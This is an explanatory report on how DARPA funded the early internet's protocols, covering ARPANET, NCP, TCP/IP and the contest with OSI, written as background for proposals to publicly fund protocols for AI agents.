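# DARPA and the funding of basic protocol research, from the early internet to AI agents

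## DARPA, protocols and the stages from research to use

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US military's agency for high-risk, long-range research. From the late 1960s it paid for much of the work behind the protocols of the early internet, which are the rules that let computers of different makes exchange data. AI agents are AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by calling software tools, buying things or dealing with other agents. Agents from different companies now need similar common rules for identifying themselves, exchanging messages and paying. Some people propose that DARPA, or a public agency like it, should fund the basic research for these protocols too, with the internet as the precedent. Different organisations did and paid for several separate jobs in creating the internet, which the usual summary, "DARPA built the internet", treats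 as one.

### Protocols, standards and code

A protocol is a set of rules for the form, order and meaning of messages between machines or programs. For example, when someone sends an email, their mail program connects to a mail server, and the two exchange short lines of text under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). The server first sends the number 220, meaning it is ready. The mail program sends a greeting with its own name, then the sender's address, then the recipient's, and after each line it waits for the server to return 250 ("accepted"). If the recipient's mailbox does not exist, the server can return 550, and the message goes no further. Otherwise the mail program signals that the text is coming, receives 354 ("go ahead"), sends the text and marks its end with a line containing only a full stop.

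The command words and three-digit codes are the form of the messages. Their order matters too, and a program that gives the recipient before the sender gets an error. The code 550 means a refusal only because the people who wrote the two programs worked from the same rules.

A standard is a specification that many parties have agreed to follow, or follow in practice. Two programmers who make up rules for their own two programs have a protocol but not a standard. SMTP is both, because the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body for the internet's protocols, publishes it and mail servers everywhere follow it. A protocol can become a standard without a committee's approval if one supplier's version spreads widely enough.

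A protocol is separate from the code that implements it. Postfix, a free mail server, and Microsoft Exchange, a commercial one, come from different teams, but they can exchange mail because both implement SMTP. Engineers call it interoperability when systems made by different parties work together. A reference implementation is working code that shows how a protocol should behave and that others can copy. These differences affect cost. The SMTP specification is about a hundred pages long and free to read, but keeping the world's mail servers running is a large, continuing expense.

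### How DARPA works

The US government set up DARPA in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its stated mission is "to create and prevent technological surprise" for national security. DARPA is part of the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025, but it is separate from the research organisations of the army, navy and air force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress, this separation lets DARPA fund work that answers no formal military requirement. This freedom matters for protocols because a branch of the armed forces would not normally order a general method of joining networks.

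Programme managers hold much of the power at DARPA. There were about 100 of them in 2021, in an agency with little more than 200 government employees. DARPA hires them from universities, companies and elsewhere, generally for three to five years, and about a quarter leave each year. A programme manager designs a programme, picks the teams and can end a project that is going badly, if the office director and the agency's director agree. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds much of American university science. NSF managers generally inherit their programmes and must convene panels of outside reviewers, which are optional at DARPA, and they choose what to fund mainly by the panels' rankings.

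So a single official with a strong conviction can back an odd idea quickly. The idea can also lose its patron when that official's term runs out. Critics whom the briefing cites complain that the turnover costs the agency its institutional memory and leads to duplicate work, and that managers find their successors in the same circles they came from. (How often the arrangement succeeds is a separate question with its own literature.)

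DARPA runs no laboratories and buys research from others, mainly through contracts. In the 2020 fiscal year, 62% of its research money went to industry and 18% to universities. Programme managers set milestones before a programme starts, and continued funding depends on a team's progress towards them. An open-ended grant, by contrast, lets a scientist follow a question wherever it leads. Since 1989 Congress has also allowed DARPA to use "other transactions", agreements outside the government's procurement regulations, which help it reach companies that would not otherwise deal with the Pentagon. DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), an open call for research ideas, accepts executive summaries for a year from August 2026 and still applies federal pricing rules to any resulting procurement contract.

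DARPA's *Structured for innovation* describes the agency's programmes as "finite in duration". They typically last three to five years, roughly the time it takes to learn whether an idea is feasible. The results then pass to those who will use, operate or sell them, a stage the agency calls transition. By DARPA's own account, its programmes do the research needed for a proof of concept, while "transition partners" lead implementation and commercialisation. This division of labour suits a new sensor or aircraft part, but a protocol needs somebody to maintain it for decades. SMTP, for example, dates from 1982, and the IETF has revised it more than once since.

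The newest official budget figures are in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the table of research spending that goes to Congress with the President's budget.

| Category | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, request |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $345 million (8.0%) | $388 million (7.7%) |
| Applied research | $1,738 million (40.2%) | $2,099 million (41.6%) |
| Advanced technology development | $2,109 million (48.8%) | $2,439 million (48.4%) |
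| Management support | $129 million (3.0%) | $113 million (2.3%) |
| Total | $4,322 million | $5,039 million |

The 2026 column leaves out another $467 million from a separate 2025 law, including $12.5 million for basic research. The 2027 column shows only requested funding. Heckman (2026) reported in *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill* that the House put off the budget decisions in September with a bill that funds the government through 11 December.

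Basic research, which seeks new knowledge or methods without a specific product in view, is a small part of what DARPA does. The Congressional Research Service put its share at 3% in 1996 and 15% in 2021, and the share has roughly halved in the five years since. The amount spent has also fallen, from about $525 million. These figures don't measure DARPA's spending on protocols, because protocol work can equally count as applied research. The 2025 column of the Department of War table lists $353 million for "Information & Communications Technology" under applied research. The later columns replace that line with broad headings such as "Warfighting Performance", so outsiders can't work out the spending on networks from them.

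DARPA has recently sent mixed signals about basic research. In May 2026 DARPA (2026) restored an old name to its information office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, under which it had funded early networking. It said the name recalls a time of studying the "core principles of computing and communication". DefenseScoop, a trade news outlet, reported that DARPA is widening its focus from long-term exploratory research to faster deployment of AI and other technology in demand. The renaming does not commit any money. The 2027 request would raise basic research funding by about $43 million but slightly reduce its share of the total.

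### Five stages

Between an idea about how machines might communicate and a service that people rely on lie five kinds of work:

1. Research: finding out whether and how something can be done, such as moving data reliably over links that lose some of it.
2. Specification: writing the rules down precisely enough that strangers can build from them.
3. Reference implementation: producing code that works and that others can study or copy.
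4. Adoption: getting other organisations to put the protocol into their products and networks.
5. Operation: running the machines, the directories of names and addresses, and the support, year after year.

The stages don't always follow a strict order. Programmers who write the first implementation find gaps in the specification, and its designers go back and fill them. Still, the stages differ in cost, the skills they require and who is likely to pay. According to DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020), DARPA-funded researchers did the early design of TCP/IP, the internet's core protocols, and a first implementation at Stanford University in 1975, and the NSF and then commercial companies ran much of the network that followed. The claim that "DARPA built the internet" therefore describes some of the stages fairly but not the last.

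For every protocol, from those of the ARPANET (DARPA's first computer network) to those for AI agents, the party that pays for a stage may not be the one that controls the result. A government can pay for a specification and leave all later changes to a standards body. A company can give away its specification and code but still decide what goes into the next version. At the adoption stage, users usually pay, because each has to change existing systems, and often nobody is in control unless a buyer as large as the Pentagon requires the protocol in everything it buys. In operation, whoever runs the directory of names can decide who gets a name.

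### Why a market may underpay for open protocols, and why it may not

An open protocol is one that anybody may use without asking or paying. It has a network effect, meaning that it is worth more to each user as more others use it. Suppose twenty firms could adopt a new protocol. Each firm gains $1 million for every other firm it can reach, and switching costs each firm $10 million.

No firm wants to switch first, because the first to switch reaches nobody and is down 10. When five have switched, each reaches four others and is still down 6. They break even when the eleventh firm switches. Every firm would like all twenty to switch, since each would then gain 19 for its 10, leaving the group 180 better off.

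Now suppose that somebody also has to design the protocol, at a cost of 50. The group still gains 130 overall (180 less 50). But a firm that pays the full design cost itself loses 41, while the other nineteen, including its competitors, gain 9 each. Economists call such benefits to others spillovers. They are the basis of the standard case for public funding, which is that private firms will do too little of any work whose gains go mostly to people who did not pay for it. The designer could try to keep more of the gain by charging a fee or keeping the rules secret, but either would put off some of the users who give the protocol its value.

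Computing's early history offers some support for the spillover argument. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of public support for computing research, describes how the federal government in the 1950s backed ideas "the private sector would not fund", partly to explore an expensive technology whose long-term uses nobody could foresee. It also notes an exception in telecommunications, where AT&T did most of the research itself, for civilian purposes. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system at the time, so it got most of the benefit from a better way of carrying calls. The exception therefore seems consistent with the spillover argument, because AT&T had few rivals that could benefit from its research.

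However, a firm can profit from funding a protocol without owning the whole network. Suppose one of the twenty firms sells software that works with the protocol and makes a profit of 4 on each of the nineteen others. Its total profit of 76 more than covers the design cost of 50, so it will pay for the protocol, give it away and do its best to persuade everyone to use it. Anthropic and Google, which published the agent protocols MCP and A2A, both sell AI services that become more useful as more tools and agents connect to them. Where such sellers exist, the spillover argument alone does not show that public money is necessary. The argument is stronger for work that helps every seller about equally, or that pays off too late for any of them to wait, and basic research is often both.

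A private firm that pays for a protocol's design also chooses the design, and it has a strong incentive to choose one that suits its own products. This drawback of private funding is not counted in the arithmetic.

Public funding of research can still leave a protocol unadopted. If an agency pays the 50, the design exists, but the first firm to switch still loses 10. Real networks sometimes get past this point because the values are unequal, unlike those in the example, and a few organisations that exchange a great deal with one another may gain from switching even if nobody else does. Otherwise somebody has to go first at a loss, or a large customer has to require the protocol. The Congressional Research Service lists DARPA's role as "initial market creator or first adopter" among the reasons experts have offered for its successes. In that role, DARPA helps with adoption as well as paying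 for research. An agency that funded research on agent protocols but stopped at the proof of concept would leave adoption to someone else.

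## ARPANET and TCP/IP: how DARPA paid for the internet's first protocols

In February 1966 Robert Taylor, head of DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, decided to connect the computers the agency was paying for at universities and research institutes. Several were time-sharing machines, which many people could use at once from separate terminals. History of Computer Communications, an online history of networking, quotes Taylor's recollections, in which he describes a community of users around each machine and asks why the communities could not reach one another.

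The official case for a network was mostly about money. Each computer centre wrote its own programs, which rarely ran on another centre's machines. *A History of the ARPANET* (1981), written for DARPA by the network's main contractor, Bolt Beranek and Newman, records an agency estimate that this duplication more than doubled the national cost of creating and maintaining software. With a network, a researcher in Utah could run a program in Los Angeles instead of rewriting it. Taylor recruited Lawrence Roberts from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to manage the programme. In his June 1968 plan, quoted in Living Internet's *Lawrence Roberts Manages The ARPANET Program*, Roberts promised "resource sharing between thousands of users".

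The future users were less keen, because a network would take 10 to 15% of their budgets and let strangers onto their computers. Roberts recalled telling the reluctant ones that they "weren't going to get any computer funding" unless they cooperated, according to History of Computer Communications' *The RFQ and Bidding*.

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, at the RAND Corporation, looked for a military network that would keep working after an attack. The National Research Council's *Development of the Internet and the World Wide Web* (1999), a chapter of its study of computing research, suggests that this work, which was separate from DARPA's, gave rise to the popular story that DARPA built the ARPANET to survive a nuclear war. Baran's 1964 reports proposed cutting data into blocks of up to 1,024 bits, each with its own address, and letting the machines at each junction pass a block along whichever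 route still worked. The US Air Force took an interest, but the project stopped because no agency could carry it out well. Baran agreed with that decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet*, because a botched attempt would have given critics proof that they were right.

Donald Davies and colleagues at Britain's National Physical Laboratory worked out a similar scheme in the mid-1960s and named the blocks packets, a term still in use. At a conference in 1967, Roberts presented a first ARPANET design, and Roger Scantlebury, from Davies's group, described the British work and cited Baran's.

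DARPA paid for the first serious attempt to build a packet-switched network for sharing computers, not for the invention of packet switching itself. No company seemed eager to build one at the time. A telephone call holds a line open throughout, which wastes most of the line's capacity when computers send data in short bursts. Telephone engineers were nonetheless sceptical of packet switching. Taylor remembered some people at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, saying flatly in 1967 that it would not work. AT&T's research served its telephone network, and packet switching was a step towards a different kind of network.

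### The request for bids

Under the early plan, each computer would dial the others by telephone and manage the traffic itself. At a planning meeting in 1967, Wesley Clark of Washington University proposed putting a small computer between each site's main computer (the host) and the telephone line. DARPA developed this into the Interface Message Processor, or IMP. This required buying an extra machine for every site, but it allowed one contractor to design the whole network of IMPs and lines, and to change it later without modifying the hosts.

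In July 1968, Roberts requested bids that included a design for a nineteen-IMP network and a price for the first four IMPs. Bolt Beranek and Newman's (BBN's) history counts twelve proposals, as does History of Computer Communications. The National Research Council's figure of "more than 100 respondents" is hard to reconcile with that, unless it includes firms that received the request but did not bid. AT&T did not bid, nor did IBM and Control Data, two of the best-known computer makers. The last two contenders were Raytheon, a defence company, and BBN, a consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. BBN won in the week before Christmas and started work on 2 January 1969.

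In the finished design, a host could hand its IMP a message of about 8,000 bits. The IMP cut the message into packets of about 1,000 bits and added to each a checksum, a number calculated from the packet's contents. The next IMP repeated the calculation. If the results matched, it sent back an acknowledgement. If not, it sent nothing, and the first IMP sent the packet again. The IMPs also exchanged estimates of delay with their neighbours so packets could avoid a busy or broken line. The last IMP put the message back together for the receiving host.

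The quarterly reports of Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), *Interface Message Processors for the ARPA Computer Network*, state the value of the contract on the cover. It was $1,430,093 in January 1970 (Heart, 1970), when the first four sites, three in California and one in Utah, were running on schedule. It rose to about $2.2 million by July (BBN, 1970) and $5,454,787 by January 1972 (BBN, 1972). Costs stayed close to the plan for two years, then rose because DARPA, encouraged by the results, kept adding sites. By July 1975 the network had 57 nodes.

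These sums do not include the leased telephone lines, most of which came from AT&T. They also exclude most of the work on the protocols that hosts used to communicate, because university programmers did that work under separate DARPA contracts. BBN's accounts therefore do not list the cost of the protocols separately.

### The Network Working Group and NCP

The request for bids described the IMPs in detail but left communication between hosts largely to the sites. To get them started, DARPA gave the problem to Elmer Shapiro of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). A few young programmers, among them Stephen Crocker of UCLA, met during the summer and autumn of 1968. In April 1969 the programmers, who called themselves the Network Working Group, began a series of working notes titled "Request for Comments", which let the other sites see what they were doing and object. The IETF, which descends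 from the group, still publishes its standards as Requests for Comments.

Agreement took almost three years. In December 1969 the group showed Roberts a first host protocol. Roberts was unhappy that it could not carry electronic mail and told them to "go back and get it right". A new version in the spring of 1970 got a very hostile reception from the sites. That August Barry Wessler, also of DARPA, ordered the group to drop some of the more general features, which ended several of the disputes. A "glitch cleaning committee" went over the protocol again in 1971, and Alex McKenzie's definitive text appeared in January 1972. (The National Research Council dates the protocol's completion to December 1970, but BBN's more detailed chronology has the committee still changing it months later.)

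The protocol is usually called NCP, after the Network Control Program, the software that ran it on each host. NCP opened and closed connections between programs on different hosts and controlled the flow of data between them. More specialised protocols relied on it, such as TELNET for logging in to a distant computer and the File Transfer Protocol for copying files.

Others wrote NCP, but DARPA's officials could end arguments about it, and they used the budget to hurry people along. Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) credits much of the project's success to DARPA paying for both the network and its first users. It also mentions freedoms that few government projects have: the work was unclassified, contractors used the network free of charge, access controls were simple, and nothing had to connect with older communication systems. BBN was praising its own project to its own customer, so its verdict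 needs some discounting, though it also wrote frankly in the same history about what went wrong.

The working group spent a great deal of effort on a protocol for sending batches of work to a distant computer. UCLA couldn't wait for it and wrote a simpler one for its IBM machine. By the time the official version was ready, about half a dozen hosts were using UCLA's. As of 1981, BBN knew of nobody who had implemented the official one.

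The second version of TELNET fixed real faults and did succeed, but it took several years to be running everywhere, where its designers had expected one. The managers of the host computers had just paid for the first version and had no budget for another, and DARPA was losing interest in the network by then. Both cases involved a small community with a single funder, which is about as favourable a setting as a new protocol could have.

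A public demonstration sped up work on the ARPANET. Robert Kahn, then at BBN, organised it for a conference in Washington in October 1972, where visitors could use dozens of terminals to run programs on distant hosts. Many sites had barely tested their network software and had to finish it in time. People used the network differently from how its planners had expected. Remote use of one program by another grew slowly, while electronic mail became what BBN called the "largest single surprise" of the programme.

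In 1975 DARPA handed the ARPANET to the Defense Communications Agency, the part of the Pentagon that ran working networks. BBN continued to operate the network under contract.

### Why NCP could not leave the ARPANET

NCP depended on the IMPs to deliver every message. Its designers expected the ARPANET to lose messages so rarely that they gave hosts no way to resend one. That was too optimistic even for the ARPANET, because the IMPs sometimes had to discard a message to clear a blockage. Bolt Beranek and Newman call the protocol "inordinately sensitive to any abnormality". This weakness was tolerable on a single network of telephone lines with an error check at every step.

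But DARPA was also funding other kinds of networks. According to DARPA, the military wanted to link tanks, planes and ships, which need radio and satellites because they cannot stay connected to a telephone line as they move. Postel (1981) wrote in *NCP/TCP Transition Plan* that it was clear from the start that NCP was inadequate for these networks.

Radio networks often lose packets, for example when a vehicle drives behind a hill or when two stations transmit at the same moment and neither gets through. A protocol that cannot resend lost packets is therefore of little use on a radio network.

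Under the original ARPANET rules, a host sent one message on a connection and waited for the acknowledgement before sending the next. This limited a connection to about 10,000 bits per second on lines that could have carried a steady 40,000. Satellites add delay because a signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach a high-orbit satellite and come down again. A message and its acknowledgement therefore take half a second, so a host that sends 1,000 bits and then waits can't exceed 2,000 bits per second, however fast the link is.

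NCP also had no way to name a machine on a different network, because an ARPANET address identified only a host on the ARPANET.

DARPA could have replaced all of these with one new network that combined wires, radio and satellites. David Clark, an MIT researcher who worked on the protocols with DARPA funding, acknowledged in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988) that a single system might have performed better. But he explained that the new protocols had to work with existing networks to be of practical use, and that different organisations would continue to run those networks. The designers therefore left each network as it was, put a common protocol in the hosts, and joined the networks with gateways, now called routers.

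### One message across two networks

The result was two protocols, the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) and the Internet Protocol (IP). Suppose a computer in a van, on a packet radio network, has a 1,500-byte report to send to a host on the ARPANET.

1. TCP in the van's computer numbers the bytes from 1 to 1,500 and cuts them into three segments, which start at bytes 1, 501 and 1,001. It keeps a copy of everything it sends and starts a timer.
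2. IP puts each segment into a datagram, a self-contained packet that carries the full addresses of the sender and the receiver. One part of an address identifies the network and the other identifies the host on that network.
3. The radio network carries each datagram to the gateway inside a radio packet of its own format.
4. The gateway, which has a connection to both networks, takes the datagram out of the radio packet. It reads the network part of the address and sends the datagram on inside an ordinary ARPANET message. If a datagram is too long for the next network, the gateway cuts it into fragments, which the receiving host joins up again.
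5. The second datagram disappears while the van is under a bridge, but the first and third arrive. TCP in the receiving host passes on bytes 1 to 500, holds bytes 1,001 to 1,500 and reports that it needs byte 501 next.
6. The van's timer runs out before any acknowledgement of the second segment arrives, so TCP sends bytes 501 to 1,000 again. The receiver fits them into the gap, hands the rest of the report over in the right order and asks for byte 1,501.

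If an acknowledgement is lost instead, the sender resends bytes the receiver already has. The receiver uses their sequence numbers to detect and discard the duplicates.

TCP handles the satellite's delay by letting the sender have many bytes in transit at once, up to a limit called the window, which the receiver sets. The speed can't exceed the window divided by the time a reply takes. With a window of 16,000 bits and a half-second wait for a reply, the maximum is 32,000 bits per second, sixteen times the speed of the host that sends 1,000 bits and then waits.

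Neither network had to change or be reliable. The gateway did not need to store information about the connection, since the two hosts had everything needed to repair it.

### From the 1974 paper to working code

Kahn moved from BBN to DARPA and in 1973 began designing the protocol with Vinton Cerf, who was at Stanford on a DARPA contract. Cerf recalled that the overall architecture and a rough protocol took about six months. They described the design that year at a meeting of the International Network Working Group in England and published it in May 1974 as *A Protocol for Packet Network Intercommunication*.

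The paper already described the gateways, the common packet format with addresses that worked across networks, the numbered bytes, the resending and the window. It allowed for 256 networks, which seemed plenty when each network was a large undertaking. Its TCP was a single program that did everything. As Clark points out, the original proposal did not divide TCP from IP, and the paper did not especially emphasize the datagram, which later became the defining feature of the design.

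The designers split TCP into TCP and IP in 1978, and speech was one of the main reasons. In a phone conversation, a packet that arrives two seconds late is useless, and skipping it is better than delaying everything behind it. They moved addressing and forwarding, which every application needs, into IP and left numbering and resending in TCP for the applications that need them.

Cerf and Kahn took part of this thinking from Louis Pouzin's group at a French government research institute. In the early 1970s the group built CIGALE, a network that forwarded each packet independently and left the hosts to recover lost packets.

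DARPA contracted with Stanford, BBN and University College London to turn the paper into something usable, according to the National Research Council. Living Internet's *TCP/IP Internet Protocol* lists early versions for nine kinds of computer and operating system, including versions from MIT, UCLA and SRI. Several teams were therefore building from the same text for very different machines, and their programs were likely to behave differently wherever the text was vague. Clark says the design changed because teams repeatedly implemented and tested it before the standard was set. The Internet Society (2016) reports several prototypes between 1975 and 1982.

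The best-known test took place on 22 November 1977. A van on a motorway near San Francisco sent data across three different networks to a computer in Los Angeles, a few hundred miles away. The data travelled by packet radio to a gateway, across the ARPANET and over a satellite network to Europe, then back to California.

Some members of the International Network Working Group were apparently not satisfied with TCP as an international standard and designed another protocol with Cerf's help. Bolt Beranek and Newman expected the new protocol to see little use. DARPA had chosen TCP and paid for several implementations of it. Bad timing also hurt the new protocol, which was ready only as the telephone companies submitted their own standard, X.25. Still, overlapping groups of people designed the two protocols, and TCP, which had a funder for its code, spread while the other did not.

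Robert Metcalfe's group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto developed Ethernet, a successful technology for linking computers within a building. The National Research Council calls it one of the few networking technologies developed without direct government funding. Ethernet still benefited considerably from indirect government funding, because it improved on Aloha, a radio network at the University of Hawaii that DARPA had helped to pay for. Xerox later gave several of its Alto personal computers to Clark's group at MIT. The group used DARPA funding to write an efficient TCP for the Alto and later one for the IBM PC, when many people thought such machines were too small to be hosts. Office networks of personal computers then accounted for much of the internet's growth in the 1980s.

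### What the designers put first

Clark's paper lists the goals of the internet's design below the basic one of connecting existing networks. They are in order of importance:

1. Communication must continue even if networks or gateways fail.
2. The internet must support several types of communication service.
3. It must accommodate a variety of networks.
4. It must allow different organisations to manage their own parts.
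5. It must be cost effective.
6. Attaching a host must take little effort.
7. It must be possible to account for the resources used.

Clark argues that ordering the goals differently would have produced an entirely different network. The designers put survival first and accounting last because they had a military setting in mind, and in wartime keeping messages moving matters more than knowing whom to bill. A design meant mainly for commercial use, Clark writes, would clearly swap the two.

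Two hosts exchanging data need a record of which bytes have been sent and received, and the first goal affects where that record is kept. If the gateways held it, losing a gateway would end the connection unless the network kept matching copies elsewhere, which is hard to do. TCP/IP keeps the record in the two hosts, so it is lost only if a host fails, which would end the connection anyway. This choice makes the sixth goal harder to meet, because every host needs a correct and fairly complicated program. In his 1981 plan, Postel wrote "DO NOT BE TEMPTED!" about shortcuts that programmers had already taken, such as not checking the checksum.

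It also makes accounting difficult. A telephone exchange sets up each call, so it can record who called whom and for how long. A gateway forwards every datagram separately and keeps no record of it, so there is nothing to base a bill on. According to Clark, accountability got very little attention in the early stages and was only coming under consideration in 1988. Designers of protocols for AI agents that spend their users' money would have to address it early, so that it is possible to establish who authorised a payment and who received it.

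It is unclear how much of this was DARPA's doing. Clark wrote the list about fifteen years after the work began and offers it as "one view" of the original objectives. The immediate aim had been the more ordinary one of letting users of the packet radio network reach the large computers on the ARPANET. Pouzin's group also arrived at independent datagrams in a civilian project, so the Pentagon's needs were not the only possible reason for that design. DARPA's influence is easier to see at the bottom of the list, where billing comes last. A telephone company could hardly have made that choice, because it depends on billing for its income.

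In notes he added to the paper in 2013, Clark called it "somewhat odd" that the list never mentions security. The first goal concerns failures, but the original text does not hint that somebody might cause them deliberately. Encryption was already known in the field, since Baran's 1964 design had built it into the network. The ARPANET, however, began as an unclassified research network for people DARPA already knew and paid, and BBN counted its lack of access controls as an advantage. Later researchers had to add protection to protocols that millions of machines were already using.

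### The switchover

By the end of 1981 the Department of Defense had adopted TCP/IP for all its packet networks, and it made the protocols an official standard in March 1982. About 200 ARPANET hosts still had to switch to them. Under Postel's plan, they had until 1 January 1983, and each organisation was responsible for adding TCP, IP and new versions of remote login, file transfer and mail to its own machines.

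To keep the first hosts that switched to TCP in touch with the rest, the plan called for most hosts to run both protocols for a while and for a few relay hosts to pass traffic between NCP-only and TCP-only hosts. Postel estimated the load on the relays by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts, which gives the number of pairs that could not communicate directly.

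| Date | Both protocols | NCP only | TCP only | Pairs needing a relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1982 | 20 | 178 | 2 | 356 |
| May 1982 | 60 | 135 | 25 | 3,375 |
| September 1982 | 100 | 85 | 45 | 3,825 |
| December 1982 | 155 | 20 | 70 | 1,400 |
| 1 January 1983 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0 |

If the original 200 hosts had split at once into two groups of 100, there would have been 10,000 such pairs. Postel called the exercise "rather speculative", and the numbers are projections, but they show why hosts that ran both protocols helped so much.

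Some sites still made no preparations. In mid-1982, according to Living Internet, Cerf, Postel and their colleagues had the IMPs refuse NCP traffic for a full day, so that only hosts with TCP/IP could communicate. They did it again for two days that autumn. The final cut-off came on 1 January 1983. But Bärwolff (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, a message to a mailing list on internet history, noted that the transition ran from early 1982 to about the middle of 1983, according to the plan and later progress reports.

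The Pentagon owned the ARPANET, so it could switch off the old protocol for anyone who missed the deadline. A private standards body can set a deadline but can't enforce it this way. Most of the organisations on the network also depended on government money. But the Pentagon's power was limited to the ARPANET, and a university or company that wasn't connected to it had no reason to care about the date.

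DARPA reached many of these outsiders by paying for a version of Unix with networking built in. Unix, an operating system from Bell Laboratories, had become the favourite of computer scientists by the late 1970s because it ran on a relatively cheap line of computers. A DARPA-funded group at the University of California, Berkeley produced the new version, and the full release came out in August 1983. Researchers took it up quickly because it came with source code that they could study and alter. It also ran on the workstations of Sun Microsystems, a new company with several founders from the Berkeley group. A department that installed Berkeley Unix for other reasons also got TCP/IP, and did not have to write any of the code that Postel had asked every ARPANET site to provide.

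## TCP/IP against OSI, and the handover to the National Science Foundation and industry

For most of the 1980s, the official plan in Washington and much of Europe was to replace TCP/IP with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of network standards that committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) were writing. Computer makers, telephone carriers and governments all backed OSI. This episode is the closest there has been to a contest between a research agency's protocols and those of formal standards committees, although governments supported both sides and OSI's designers borrowed heavily from TCP/IP.

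### How the OSI committees worked

OSI grew out of the CCITT's rejection of a protocol that the International Network Working Group submitted in 1975. The CCITT was the body in which the world's telephone carriers agreed their standards, and the carriers' engineers considered the protocol risky and untested, according to *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013), a history that draws on interviews with OSI's veterans. The carriers and IBM preferred virtual circuits, in which the network sets up a path before any data moves and tracks it until the end, much like a telephone call. Louis Pouzin complained that they would accept packet switching only "as long as it looks just like circuit switching". Vinton Cerf resigned as the group's chairman and went to work at DARPA, where he and Robert Kahn could develop TCP with contractors the agency paid. Many of the others took their case to ISO, which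 sets standards for many industries.

The British computer industry proposed the ISO committee in 1977, with American and French support, partly for commercial reasons. Standards for "open working" would let customers mix equipment from different makers, which would loosen the hold of IBM and the telephone monopolies. General Motors became a leading supporter because its dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers used largely incompatible machines.

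The committee's chairman, the American database expert Charles Bachman, started with a reference model and left the protocols for later. The model divides communication into seven layers, from the cable (layer 1) to applications such as email (layer 7). Each layer uses the services of the one below it, so the people writing a file transfer standard don't need to know whether the data will travel by cable or radio. IP corresponds roughly to layer 3 and TCP to layer 4. The layers also let ISO split the work among committees. Every proposal had to pass through four stages: working draft, draft proposed standard, draft international standard and international standard.

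Any interested party could take part in designing OSI. Delegates from ten countries came to the first full meeting in 1978, and hundreds of engineers eventually attended the committees. John Day, an American delegate, recalled that IBM's representatives played the others "like a violin" to keep the work in line with IBM's interests. The computer engineers and telephone engineers never settled their argument over virtual circuits. They put both sides' designs into OSI as options, which made it larger and meant that two products could follow OSI and still fail to work together.

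### The 1985 study

By 1983 the US Defense Department had made TCP/IP its standard, while another part of the government, the National Bureau of Standards, was promoting TP-4, OSI's counterpart to TCP. The Bureau was a Commerce Department laboratory that later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had based its requirements for TP-4 on what TCP did, but the protocol ISO produced was not compatible with TCP. A manufacturer that wanted to sell to both the Pentagon and the rest of the world needed two product lines for the same job. In May 1983 the two departments asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science and technology, to resolve the conflict.

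The National Research Council's *Transport Protocols for Department of Defense Data Networks* (1985) found the two transport protocols functionally equivalent. The differences included how they opened a connection and controlled the flow of data, but the committee thought neither "intrinsically superior". ISO's version of IP allowed addresses to vary in length, which would matter later, while the Pentagon's version fixed them at 32 bits, enough for about four billion addresses.

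TCP had ten years of development behind it, and the ARPANET alone was using it to carry about 500 million packets a month. TP-4 was about two years old, and no large working network used it. The committee still recommended that the Defense Department adopt TP-4 alongside TCP and move towards using only TP-4.

The committee's reasons were economic. About twenty computer makers had announced support for TP-4, and the committee expected products to be widely available within two years. It estimated that the Pentagon would save 30 to 80% by buying commercial products, because the makers could spread their costs over many more customers. The Pentagon could also communicate with NATO, which had chosen the ISO standards. A majority wanted the Pentagon to start specifying TP-4 at once, because it would later have to convert every TCP network it bought in the meantime. A minority wanted a demonstration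 of up to eighteen months first, but nobody recommended keeping TCP and putting off the decision.

The committee predicted little demand for TCP outside the United States and expected American demand to disappear as the Pentagon converted its networks. This forecast was wrong, and vested interests do not seem to fully explain the mistake. Four of the ten members worked for computer makers, but Lawrence Landweber and David Farber had helped to found a university network that used TCP, and Carl Sunshine had written the first full TCP specification with Cerf and another colleague. The committee seems to have relied too much on announcements by the twenty makers, which had promised to support TP-4 in future products, mostly without naming a product or a date.

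The Pentagon responded more cautiously, in an April 1985 letter from Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense, which Postel (1985) circulated to internet researchers in *A DoD Statement on the NRC Report*. Latham promised to adopt international standards as fast as possible once they were available, but noted that TP-4 was not yet "a proven commercial offering". He asked for a transition plan based on the minority's proposal. Russell's statement that the department officially embraced the study's conclusions is true of the goal, but the department had attached a condition and kept buying TCP in the meantime.

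### GOSIP, the federal purchasing rule

Two years later, Latham judged that OSI had made enough progress. In a July 1987 memorandum, published in *A DoD Statement on Open Systems Interconnection Protocols* (Latham, 1988), he allowed the armed services to use OSI's mail and file transfer protocols as "experimental co-standards". He intended OSI to become the "sole mandatory" set of protocols later. The Department of Defense's *Open Systems Interconnection Protocols* (1988) set August 1990 as the date for this change, which would demote the protocols DARPA had been developing since 1973.

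The same deadline applied to the civilian agencies. The Commerce Department had issued the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP), a list of the OSI protocols and options that federal buyers should ask for, because some of OSI's many options were incompatible with one another. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) confirmed that, from 15 August 1990, agencies had to specify GOSIP when they bought network products that provided the same functions as its protocols.

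The internet's leaders went along with the plan, at least publicly. In *Explaining the Role of GOSIP*, Cerf and Mills (1990) wrote that the internet community was "fully committed" to integrating OSI. Mills worked at NIST, which had published GOSIP. He and Cerf expected DARPA, NSF and other agencies to provide OSI services on their networks.

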